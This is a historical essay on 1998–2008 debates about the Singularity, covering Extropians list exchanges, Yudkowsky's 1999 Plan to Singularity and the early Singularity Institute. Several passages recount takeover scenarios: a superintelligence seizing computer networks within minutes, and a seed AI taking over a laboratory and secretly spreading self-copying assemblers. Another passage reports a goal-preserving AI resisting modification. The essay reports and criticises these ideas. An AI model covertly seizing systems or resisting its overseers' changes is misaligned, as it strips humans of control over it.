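In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities in under five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, he thought the project would probably take ten years. He believed that humanity already had the necessary resources and had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

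In his formal comment, he wrote that his own guess had been the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030. His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", but he called this a target date and said he would not be surprised if the Singularity came the next day. The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported that a number of scientists expected it around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020.

Yudkowsky opened the comment by warning readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligences would upgrade people or use their atoms as spare parts. He reasoned that such minds would know better than humans what was good, so if they exterminated people, they would have compelling reasons. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment, but this made him suspicious. He noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had presented their goal as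 both good and inevitable, whether or not it was.

### Max More's "Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More was sure that human-level AI was possible, but he doubted that it would quickly lead to superintelligence or that superintelligence would quickly transform the world. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists had not made anyone smarter. He saw no reason why AIs should do better merely by thinking faster, since they would still have limited imaginations and would have to wait for experimental results. He thought superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

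Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of companies, governments and slower machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from integrating people more closely with machines, so it would spread widely through the economy. He wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He made an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robotics came first, because physical changes could then happen much faster.

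Damien Sullivan suggested that much of the expected change had already happened. He argued that companies that build things like the Boeing 747 are in a sense already superhuman, because no single person fully understands such a plane. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies, but Sullivan's remark supports More's view that any new superhuman mind would have to work among powerful organizations.

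Anders Sandberg asked whether one small group might get far ahead of everyone else. He noted that cellular phones had spread from the rich to a large part of the Swedish population since the 1980s, and that newer technologies seemed to spread faster than older ones. He added that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

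In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubts about the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that an AI with all the human abilities would already be far better than a human, because it could combine them with a computer's speed and accuracy, like a Kasparov who could pause for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue checked a million moves. He added that it might also have a sense for code comparable to human vision, and so write far better programs than its creators could.

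He took seriously the possibility that AIs would get stuck at the human level, since all humans are at roughly that level. But a process much simpler than human intelligence wires the brain, under the direction of the genes, so the fact that people have not redesigned their own brains is weak evidence about what an AI that can rewrite its own program could do. The first version might be very inefficient and need a hundred times the brain's computing power. Once it became as efficient as the brain, its original level of intelligence would occupy only 1% of that power, and it could use the rest to become smarter. If the AI did get stuck at the human level, he thought it would break through within ten years at most.

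This is a reasonable answer to More's doubts about how quickly AI would improve, but it does not address the rest of his case, which is that an AI could become superintelligent overnight and still have to wait for factories, customers and permits. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to avoid these delays by developing nanotechnology almost at once.

### Nanotechnology and evolved hardware

Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon, and that nobody could tell which would come first. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would provide more than enough computing power for AI. With that power, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which breed programs by a kind of natural selection, would probably succeed in as little as a few years. If the software proved too hard to write,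 people could upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed.

Bostrom didn't think nanotechnology alone would cause a Singularity, because humans would struggle to design the complicated machines it could build. He thought superintelligence might cause one even without nanotechnology, although it could not then turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. Vinge agreed that people with nanotechnology but no superintelligence would eventually make little further progress, because their tools and design problems would become too complex. Bostrom's comment gives a plausible reason to expect fast change, but it makes the timing depend on two uncertain dates instead of one.

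Two months before the debate, Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, had described a route that needed hardly any human design. Engineers already had chips with circuits that a program could rearrange. If a genetic algorithm rearranged them, people would only have to define success, which they might do informally. The resulting circuits would be compact and robust, though possibly nobody would understand them. Leitl thought this would remove the human programmer as a bottleneck.

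He imagined a future in which every cellar contained powerful chips of this kind, linked by fast connections. A tiny program, not even a conscious one, could then be enough to start a superintelligence. If network security was still as poor as in 1998, the superintelligence might take over the network within minutes, perhaps without interrupting service, and would no longer need the person who started it. Within days, it could work out how to make a molecular machine that copies itself.

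Alexander Chislenko, who also wrote a comment for Hanson, gave reasons to expect slower progress. He said genetic algorithms have to test many candidates, which takes a long time if each one has to control a spacecraft and is unacceptable if each has to run a nuclear power plant or a heart transplant. He also warned against expecting too much from hardware. If programmers could already model a small insect, he argued, a million times more memory and speed would by themselves produce only "a lot of very fast insects".

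### Trends and predictability

Chislenko had a more general objection to forecasts based on a single trend. He thought people always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space. When growth in population and energy use slowed, they moved on, and by 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge conceded the pattern but thought computing power deserved special attention because of its plausible connection with intelligence. That is a good reason to watch computing power, but Chislenko could still be right that the trend would slow before it produced a mind.

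Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, thought Vinge's Singularity required three separate hypotheses. The first was that AIs would dominate every area of life in which human superiority had been important. The second was that nobody would be able to make predictions beyond that point. The third was that even trying would be pointless, because new technology would make possible everything the laws of physics allow.

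Nielsen was most interested in refuting the last two, but he also considered the idea of dominant AI "highly questionable". He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to rule, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, or may want different resources than humans do. He also argued that humans and bacteria can both reasonably claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Vinge accepted that superhuman minds might prefer to live somewhere like the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that some of the less capable ones might stay behind.

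Nielsen pointed out that, given what physics and computer science already show, even a superintelligence almost certainly could not send signals faster than light, copy an unknown quantum state or efficiently solve certain mathematical problems. Bostrom argued that people could predict more than such limits, because a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake. For example, it would be easy to predict the behavior of a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe into park benches. These arguments do not give a date for superintelligence, but they count against the common claim that nobody could usefully think about what would follow it.

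### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's complaint

On 15 September Vinge ranked the scenarios by likelihood, while admitting that it was "really foolish" to bet on them.

| Rank | Scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | A very hard takeoff in a system spread over many small networked processors |
| 2 | No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity |
| 3 (tied) | Intelligence amplification |
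| 3 (tied) | "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into one global organism |

Vinge gave no probabilities, so his ranking does not show how much more likely he considered the top scenario than the others. The ranking differs from his 1993 essay, in which he favored amplification over pure AI and considered weak hardware the main obstacle. He now considered failure through bad software more likely than success through amplification. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be "ever so much safer", so his most likely scenario was also among the most dangerous by his own account.

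Hanson was disappointed. He had chosen Vinge's version of the idea to keep the discussion focused, and now conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come once superhuman minds existed. He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would then change, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Hanson had the same complaint about Drexler and nanotechnology.

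Yudkowsky had already objected to Hanson's framing of the debate. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test without a specific model of an AI. When Hanson protested that he had asked only about Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky replied that he was "asking about *Earth's* Singularity", which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. Hanson's complaint still seems justified. Vinge had offered an analogy between fast simulation and evolution, and repeated it when people asked for more. Yudkowsky was willing to supply an argument, but it depended on an AI design that nobody had built.

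On 18 September Yudkowsky summed up the debate in a parody of the King James Bible. In it, a mathematician, an economist, a nanotechnologist and an AI designer each describe the Singularity in terms of their own profession. Each knows a little about the others' fields but trusts his own most, and at the end "they are still debating".

### Diminishing returns in recent philosophy

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad revived Hanson's objection with better data. He compares finding good ideas to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold,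 and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from whoever is studying it.

Thorstad adds that one slow component can hold back a whole system. Eliminating nine-tenths of a program's running time, for example, makes it only ten times faster. Like Chislenko, he uses population growth as a warning, citing a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. In the working paper, he called the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis "implausible", but in the version for *Philosophical Studies* he made the weaker claim that they were "undersupported".

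Other philosophers have replied. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis with philosophical and empirical arguments. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI enough to affect safety.

Thorstad's data show that chip research got harder, but not that it would have got harder fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion if AIs had been doing it. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it increased about three-million-fold, while the research needed for each doubling increased only eighteen-fold. Suppose the researchers had been AIs running on those chips, and their ability had grown in proportion to capacity. The difficulty of their work would have risen only as about the fifth root of their ability, far too slowly to prevent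 an explosion in the example of the 1% smarter engineer.

This reply assumes that a computer with twice the capacity does twice as much research, which may be much too generous. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that computer chess ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. But each additional 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Nobody in the 1998 debate had proposed a unit for measuring intelligence.

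## Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1999–2000

In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky said he could build a superhuman AI in five to ten years if he had enough money and computing power. He spent much of the next two years working out how to get them. On 28 April 1999 he thought he saw a complete path from a new programming language to a self-improving AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes that path, with long sections on fundraising, patents and public relations. Yudkowsky, then about twenty, wrote that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan.

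Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive within about ten years and start a war that might kill everyone. He argued that only a superintelligence could prevent this, and that AI was the easiest kind of superintelligence to speed up. In October 1999 he told a mailing list that, if all this was true, the best course was "to create AI as fast as possible".

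### The forecast and the target

Yudkowsky dated technologies in what he called "current rate, no Singularity" (CRNS) time. A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work on it continued at its existing pace, without help from the other technologies on his list.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
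| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands or implants that link mind and computer | 2020 |
| People with brains altered in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky gave a full range of dates only for nanotechnology. Drexler had predicted in a 1995 *Wired* article that it would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky at first gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. His other dates were "best guesses", and he did not explain how he arrived at them.

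Yudkowsky wanted the AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought it had to be built before nanotechnology. He stressed that he was describing how to change the future, not giving the most likely date. His forecast for AI without a special effort was still 2020. To meet the target, developers starting in 2000 would have to make twenty years of progress in five or ten, working two to four times as fast. Uploading in the same time would have required forty years of progress, or working four to eight times as fast.

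Yudkowsky did not expect AI to arrive before nanotechnology. In March 1999, he estimated that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, but he expected a nanotechnological war ("nanowar") before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. Nanotechnology comes first in both comparisons, so AI could arrive first only if its development went unusually well and that of nanotechnology did not.

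Yudkowsky compared plans by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In one of his examples, the first action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while the second has chances of 20% and 45%. The second action lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by five, so it is better if a nanowar would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. He admitted that he never actually did the arithmetic, because rough relative sizes were usually enough to choose between plans. But he used the same reasoning to argue that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI, since infighting would delay both and make a nanowar more likely.

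### Would nanotechnology lead to a devastating war?

Yudkowsky worried less about "gray goo", machines that copy themselves out of control, than about people deliberately using nanotechnology as a weapon. He expected powerful organizations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keep everyone else from getting it, and use it for blackmail or attack. He thought the world had avoided nuclear war only because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations, which nanotechnological weapons would lack.

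In a list post that August, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how such a war could start. If a company such as Zyvex, which was working on nanotechnology, succeeded in developing it, he thought the United States government would probably confiscate the technology. The government would then either conquer the world or try to keep the secret, and if the secret got out, another country might launch a nuclear strike before it was too late. He expected military goo about three months after the first nanotechnology, and thought no one would ever have a shield against it.

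Mark Gubrud made a more careful case for instability in a paper in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He argued that when automated factories can produce weapons very quickly, rivals of roughly equal strength feel pressure to start rearming first. Once their forces are in close contact at sea and in space, whoever strikes first has an advantage. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, become vulnerable to new kinds of attack, so they no longer deter reliably. This is a good reason to fear a war, but the claim that such a war would kill everyone is much stronger.

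Yudkowsky found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He could not find an account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage or how long the software for each stage would take to write. His confidence in the outcome is therefore hard to justify.

Some list members doubted the whole discussion. Lyle Burkhead told the participants in March 1999 that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had asked whether anyone really checked such ideas against reality. Sandberg pointed out that technology does not necessarily jump ahead, that economics always plays a part, and that if one party has a technology, many others probably have it or are close. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, "So why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" His reply shows that a high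 probability is possible but gives no reason to choose 70% over 1%.

Nobody had built molecular nanotechnology by 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's 95% range, and nobody has built it since. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his forecasting record, lists the prediction among his "fairly clearcut" mistakes and gives his date as "no later than 2010". In the *Plan*, 2010 was only the midpoint, so missing that year matters much less than missing the whole range.

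### Could only a superintelligence prevent it?

Other people on the list suggested leaving Earth. A member called den Otter wanted a spacecraft or a Mars colony that could keep people alive for ten years or more while research on uploading continued. Yudkowsky called the Mars colony "effectively impossible" and doubted that even a nearer space station would be ready in time. But he wrote in the *Plan* that if nanotechnology came first, the top priority would be to save some part of humanity, most likely in a survival station in space, and that engineers should do as much of the design work as possible in advance.

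He had several other fallbacks. The one he thought most effective was to design an AI that could run only on the vastly more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible, and to start it as soon as they existed. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. He also considered expanding a human brain with tiny devices attached to its neurons. In case of nuclear war, he proposed storing knowledge about AI in Australia, so that the survivors would have a better chance next time.

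Yudkowsky rejected the more obvious remedy of stopping nanotechnology. He thought he could hold back only the people he could influence, who were "probably the best of all evils", and that others would develop it anyway. Another list member asked why nanotechnology should not also have an open-source movement, so that it would not be left to secretive governments and corporations. This would have addressed the risk of one country monopolizing it, but would also have put the weapons within reach of many more people.

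In October 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that nanowar and superintelligence were the only two realistic outcomes. This left out an outcome he had considered realistic in August, when he wrote that the confiscation of nanotechnology would end "either in a dictatorship or in a nanowar". A dictatorship with a monopoly on nanotechnology would be terrible, but people would survive it.

Den Otter objected that even if only a superintelligence could prevent the war, it might do worse damage itself. Comparing superintelligence with nanotechnology, den Otter said, was like comparing God with "monkeys with fancy toys", and hoping that an AI would be benevolent was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity down. He thought the two technologies were equally destructive as weapons, since it makes little difference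 whether the planet is vaporized or burned to charcoal, but that an AI, unlike nanotechnology, could have a conscience.

Xiaoguang Li restated the argument step by step, and Yudkowsky agreed with the summary. Li then questioned whether creating a superintelligence would improve humanity's chances, and thought it more than 99% likely that humans would be insignificant to such a being. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, but put the chance of surviving between 10% and 60%.

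With odds like these, hurrying makes sense only if humanity's chances without a superintelligence are even worse. Yudkowsky believed they were, and called the next best option "an order of magnitude less attractive". If he meant the chance of survival, that option offered between 1% and 6%. The case for hurrying therefore depended almost entirely on the forecast of a nanowar. By his own figures, a successful crash program would have meant accepting a 40% to 90% chance of extinction to avoid a war that did not happen.

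### Was AI the easiest route to speed up?

Yudkowsky's practical case for AI was that people could work on software almost anywhere. If a government tried to stop them, they could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers with encrypted connections. Surgically enhancing a living brain would require a complete hospital, scanning equipment and a laboratory. Uploading would require either nanotechnology or a laboratory too large to hide.

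Yudkowsky also thought AI would attract more help than den Otter's alternative, a group that would pool its money and brainpower and upload all its members at the same moment, so that none would be at another's mercy. He pointed out that anyone determined to be among the first uploads could cooperate with only a small group, and could not rely on open-source volunteers or charitable foundations. Michael Lorrey, another participant in the discussion, objected to den Otter that someone had to be first, and suggested screening the candidates with lie detectors. Den Otter thought the most dangerous people would pass.

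The 2040 date for uploading had a weaker basis. Yudkowsky had attributed it to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Den Otter looked up the paper and found only the conclusion that researchers could determine the brain's structure with about a billion dollars and the technology of the next ten to twenty years. Yudkowsky admitted that den Otter was right, but said he still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere. He also noted that the paper was about obtaining a wiring diagram, which he did not think would be enough to make an upload.

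Den Otter also asked how uploading could take another twenty-five years after nanotechnology arrived. Yudkowsky replied that CRNS dates leave out help from other technologies, and that with nanotechnology uploading would take about four years. This is a good answer, and it makes the missing source less important, because if military goo takes three months and uploading takes four years, uploads arrive too late to prevent a war even if 2040 is far too pessimistic.

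But AI is not necessarily easy just because uploading is hard to speed up. Adding programmers gets more code written, though it may not lead to a missing discovery any sooner. Yudkowsky accepted that a seed AI would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history, but he thought he already had the main ideas, so most of the remaining work would be programming.

### A mind written by hand

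A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its increased intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky expected it to need a tremendous amount of original programming. He rejected the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, although Bostrom had recently guessed that the brain might use only two or three learning rules.

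Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, Lenat's program for improving its own rules of thumb. He considered it the only real attempt at a complete artificial mind, and found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure. Eurisko had produced promising results in subjects from games to chip design, but its source code was not available, so he had to judge the program from Lenat's papers.

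Yudkowsky's AI would consist of modules for different subjects, such as chess, cash flow or computer code. Each module would let the AI represent the objects in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand their purposes, and invent new designs to meet a goal. The module for computer code was the most important, because it would give the AI the sense for code that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1998. He compared a human programmer, who lacks this sense, to a blind person painting a picture one pixel at a time.

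In the first version, called Chrystalyn, people would write the modules and connect them by hand. They would also develop Flare, a programming language that made it easy to attach notes to any part of a program. Later versions would learn to connect the modules themselves and to translate between Flare and the machine code that processors run, after which an AI could read and optimize every part of its own program. For the final version, Elisson, the developers would explain the whole design, including the reasons behind it, in a form the AI could understand and change.

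None of this existed yet. Yudkowsky had over half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described Chrystalyn as "simply an idea". He hoped for a usable version of Flare within one or two years and an AI that did "something cool" within two or three. He did not expect many users in less than four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". If the first four years went well, he thought six more should be enough for the rest, which would mean finishing in 2010. He called all of these wild guesses and thought it pointless to schedule anything after the first versions, so the six years look like the time left before the deadline rather than an estimate of how long the work would take.

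*Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky's 1998 essay answering Max More, describes how he expected the final stage to go. As in his exchange with Hanson, he expected an AI to use its intelligence to make its code more efficient, which would in turn make it more intelligent. Whether this continues depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If each gain is half as large, for example, the total is only twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and the AI gets stuck. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the improvement keeps going. Yudkowsky called the point where sustained improvement begins the "Transcend Point".

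Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would get stuck just before it understood its own architecture. Eurisko had stopped at about that stage because it could not write the code it needed for new subjects. He thought an AI that got past this obstacle would rise through the human level without stopping. He attached "no great force" to the guess that this would be the last obstacle, but the *Plan* depended heavily on it. If the AI stopped at the human level instead, he wrote, the project would have to "grit [its] teeth, go public" and hope for the best.

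### Computing power and 8 January 2008

The *Plan* covers three possibilities for the computer that would run Elisson. The Singularity Institute might already have adequate machines in its basement. If not, it might be able to rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars, and would do so quietly. If even the best available machine was too weak, the researchers would keep working and try again when someone built a better one.

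Yudkowsky had originally wanted to use the whole Internet. *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted on 18 October 1999, gives a script for how this might happen. He called it his "hoped-for timeline", so it was neither a forecast nor the official target. In it, nothing disturbs the world order until 2007. By then people have adopted Planetary Computing Day, a custom of donating all the planet's spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of each month. The Singularity Institute invented the custom, and its sympathizers run it. In July 2007 the Institute asks for the January 2008 date and announces, in a press release full of jargon, that it is testing an AI.

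| Time on 8 January 2008 (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| When the date reaches the first time zone | The seed AI starts running |
| 9 a.m. | It gets past its last obstacle and begins to rewrite itself |
| 10 a.m. | It takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement |
| 11 a.m. | Its first assembler copies itself throughout the atmosphere, unseen |
| 2 p.m. | The Singularity occurs worldwide |

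"No fuss. No mess. No time to panic," Yudkowsky wrote. The *Plan* describes a slower version of the same ending. The basement laboratory would have a scanning tunneling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to use these to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks, though he admitted he was not an expert and could be "totally off base". The assemblers would multiply in secret until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. After that, the world's 150,000 daily deaths would end.

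List members answered the post with jokes and some good objections. Bryan Moss suggested that in the years when "nothing much happens" Yudkowsky would have to found the Institute, write the software and impress people enough to make them donate. Moss also pointed out that a press release from the Singularity Institute could hardly avoid the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky called this "a darned good point" and admitted there was a trade-off, because a project that kept too quiet would not get the resources it needed. He leaned toward openness because opponents would accuse the group of plotting the end of life as we know it whether or not it admitted to the plan.

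Moss's most serious objection was that by 2007 people would be able to sell their spare computing power. Someone who could trade it for mortgage payments or a better video game would be unlikely to give it away. Yudkowsky agreed, listed a few alternatives, and told Moss to ask again in a couple of weeks.

Another member, Sayke, wrote a sequel in which Yudkowsky climbs onto the Institute's roof and shouts to the new AI that he wants to know the meaning of life. The AI recognizes one of its creators, decides it need not answer, and orders its machines to "disassemble the monkey". Yudkowsky argued that if superintelligences disliked mortals, mortals were doomed whatever they did. He accused Sayke of preferring a more dangerous path because it felt like doing something about the risk. This criticism would be fair if nobody could affect how a superintelligence treated people, but Yudkowsky had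 not shown that.

The 2000 version of the *Plan* no longer included the Internet scheme. Yudkowsky had thrown out large, carefully polished parts of an earlier draft because running the AI across the Internet gave too many opportunities for things to go wrong. He mainly worried that a project on everybody's computers would be a tempting target for protesters and regulators. He thought one on a rented supercomputer might escape their notice.

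Giving up the Internet made the deadline harder to meet. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had guessed that an efficiently written seed AI might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power. By that estimate, the Internet of 1998 might have had enough, but a single supercomputer would not until about 2018, eight years after the deadline. Moravec was more optimistic and expected supercomputers to match the whole brain by about 2008.

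### From an open-source industry to a private team

Yudkowsky thought that no single project with realistic funding could write a mind, because it would use up its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He wanted AI to develop as quickly as the World Wide Web had, with a small group creating the core technology and people all over the world supplying the content.

The core would be open source, so anyone could use and improve it. Volunteers would join because the project was exciting, and companies because it would save them money. Yudkowsky wanted to sell AI as a tool for writing and debugging software, since information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. He avoided the usual promise that AI would replace human experts. Work on programming tools would also teach AIs to understand code, which they would need to improve themselves.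 Thousands of firms would then have a reason to pay for progress toward a seed AI, even if they had never heard of the Singularity.

A non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would start the process and carry out the last step. Yudkowsky estimated that it needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He thought it should definitely reach the Singularity with between $100 million and $1 billion. He hoped to raise most of this from Silicon Valley millionaires. He ruled out venture capital because investors would want to own the technology, and because by the time a company had gone public "the planet will probably have fried". Patents also threatened the schedule, because they last twenty years in the United States and a patent on an essential algorithm would outlast the deadline. He therefore proposed a license that would require anyone building on his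 code to let open-source projects use their inventions.

He also planned for the possibility that the government would make AI research too difficult. The project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, or its programmers could go underground and submit code anonymously. He most feared the Institute's own board, which might lose its nerve when the AI was nearly ready, or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws" (fixed rules of conduct like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories). On who should decide how to program the final AI, he wrote, "Well, me, of course." More generally, he thought the decision should belong to whoever knew most about the AI. To protect the engineers, he wanted them to be free to quit together, take the public code with them and start a new institute.

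Yudkowsky's plan was for companies and volunteers everywhere to help build the AI, while a few engineers would decide its goals and when to turn it on. Most of the others would not know what they were contributing to. It is hard to see how this could have stayed secret, and Yudkowsky doubted it too. He wrote that the safest path was probably not possible, because it depended on nobody outside a small group of technology enthusiasts hearing about the Singularity and believing in it.

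Yudkowsky changed the plan almost at once. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete. The Institute did not intend to use open-source development, he wrote, and might not need an AI industry. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

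Yudkowsky attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. He cited a new edition of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, as evidence, rather than a working program. About a year earlier, he had believed that a mind was too complex for any one project. He now believed that a small team could write it, and he had changed his mind mostly by thinking. A closed project also had no public code for dissatisfied engineers to take elsewhere, so he had given up part of the protection he had designed for them.

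### What Yudkowsky later rejected

In October 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that if benevolent superintelligences were possible, it would be because nothing prevented their creation, not because humans had made a heroic effort. On this view, delaying an AI to make it safer has little point. The *Plan* calls for precautions in the AI's goal system, but he also listed "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature leader should be willing to take.

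Yudkowsky had abandoned this view by December 2004, when he told the SL4 list that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He thought he would have made the mistake even if nobody on the Extropians list had argued with him about it. His belief in inevitable benevolence could fit with the 10% to 60% chance of human survival he had given Li, because in 1998 he had also believed that superintelligences would know better than humans what was good. He could expect them to do the right thing without being sure that humanity would survive.

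In autobiographical posts in 2008, Yudkowsky criticized his early plans for building AI, mainly because they had not taken into account how difficult and important it would be to give an AI the right goals. This mistake was separate from his expectation of nanotechnology by about 2010. Even if that forecast had been correct, an AI with the wrong goals would have been just as dangerous, because it would have replaced one catastrophe with another. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

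## The Singularity Institute and its critics, 2000–2008

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, with Brian Atkins as director and Yudkowsky as research fellow. At first it aimed to build a seed AI as soon as possible, as Yudkowsky had proposed in his 1999 plan. Within a few years, Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would probably be fatal unless its builders first worked out how to give it safe goals. This changed which dates mattered to the Institute and whom it expected to build the AI. Its critics disagreed about both. Some worked at small AI companies and expected to build such an AI through ordinary product development. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the most powerful AIs would belong to the richest organizations.

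### The target dates

Yudkowsky once guessed that the Singularity would occur between 2005 and 2020, but nobody had built a superintelligence by 2020. He had started with a narrower range, about 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outward until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside them. He gave no probability for the wider range. People who widen a best guess this way tend to end up with a range that is still too narrow, because they stop at the first dates that feel safe.

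In the Institute's early days, 2005 was still Yudkowsky's target date. He thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it with AI if someone gave him $100 million a year. The Institute hoped to finish in about 2008. (The writer Kevin Kelly later treated 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction.)

Yudkowsky never received anything close to $100 million a year. The Institute's funding doubled every year until 2002 but remained tiny. In May 2004, the Institute used *The SIAI Voice* (2004) to ask major donors to match a $10,000 grant for his work, one ten-thousandth of the yearly sum he had wanted. The missed target is therefore weak evidence about what he could have done with that sum. The missed window is stronger evidence against his judgment, because he meant it as a guess about what would actually happen.

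### Why safe goals came first

Yudkowsky called an AI with safe and benevolent goals a "Friendly AI", and in 2001 he wrote a long document, *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design one. In it he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and those researchers to be the most likely to solve the problem of safe goals.

By December 2004, Yudkowsky thought that building safe AI was a harder problem than building AI. In a message to the SL4 list, he recalled once thinking he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He had since decided that an AI would not acquire safe goals by accident, and that its builders would have to use only algorithms they understood, fit them all into one theory, and keep the AI from modifying itself in ways that would probably, but not certainly, work.

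The last requirement is the strictest. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites itself, there is a 99.9% chance that its goals survive unchanged. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that they are still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A seed AI might rewrite itself far more than a thousand times.

Yudkowsky thought an AI would try to protect its goals. On his website, he compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed. He reasoned that a mind that could modify itself precisely would likewise tend to keep its original goals, and that the first such mind might determine the future. He therefore wanted a formal theory of how a mind could change every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes.

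The new view turned the Institute's schedule into a race, in which someone had to finish a Friendly AI before anyone else built a self-improving AI without safe goals. Yudkowsky considered the unsafe AI difficult to build, but easier than a Friendly one. The Institute's precautions would delay its own AI but no one else's. The deadline, which in the 1999 plan had come from nanotechnology, now came from other AI researchers, and nobody knew when it would fall.

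### A very small team

If safety depended on understanding, the Institute needed a few exceptional people more than a large staff. Yudkowsky's recruiting essay, *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, had a forbidding reputation, and some later readers spoke of the "above-genius-level" team he would need. High standards also discouraged some candidates, and the Institute's later *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows* reported that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had not contacted it because they weren't sure they were good enough.

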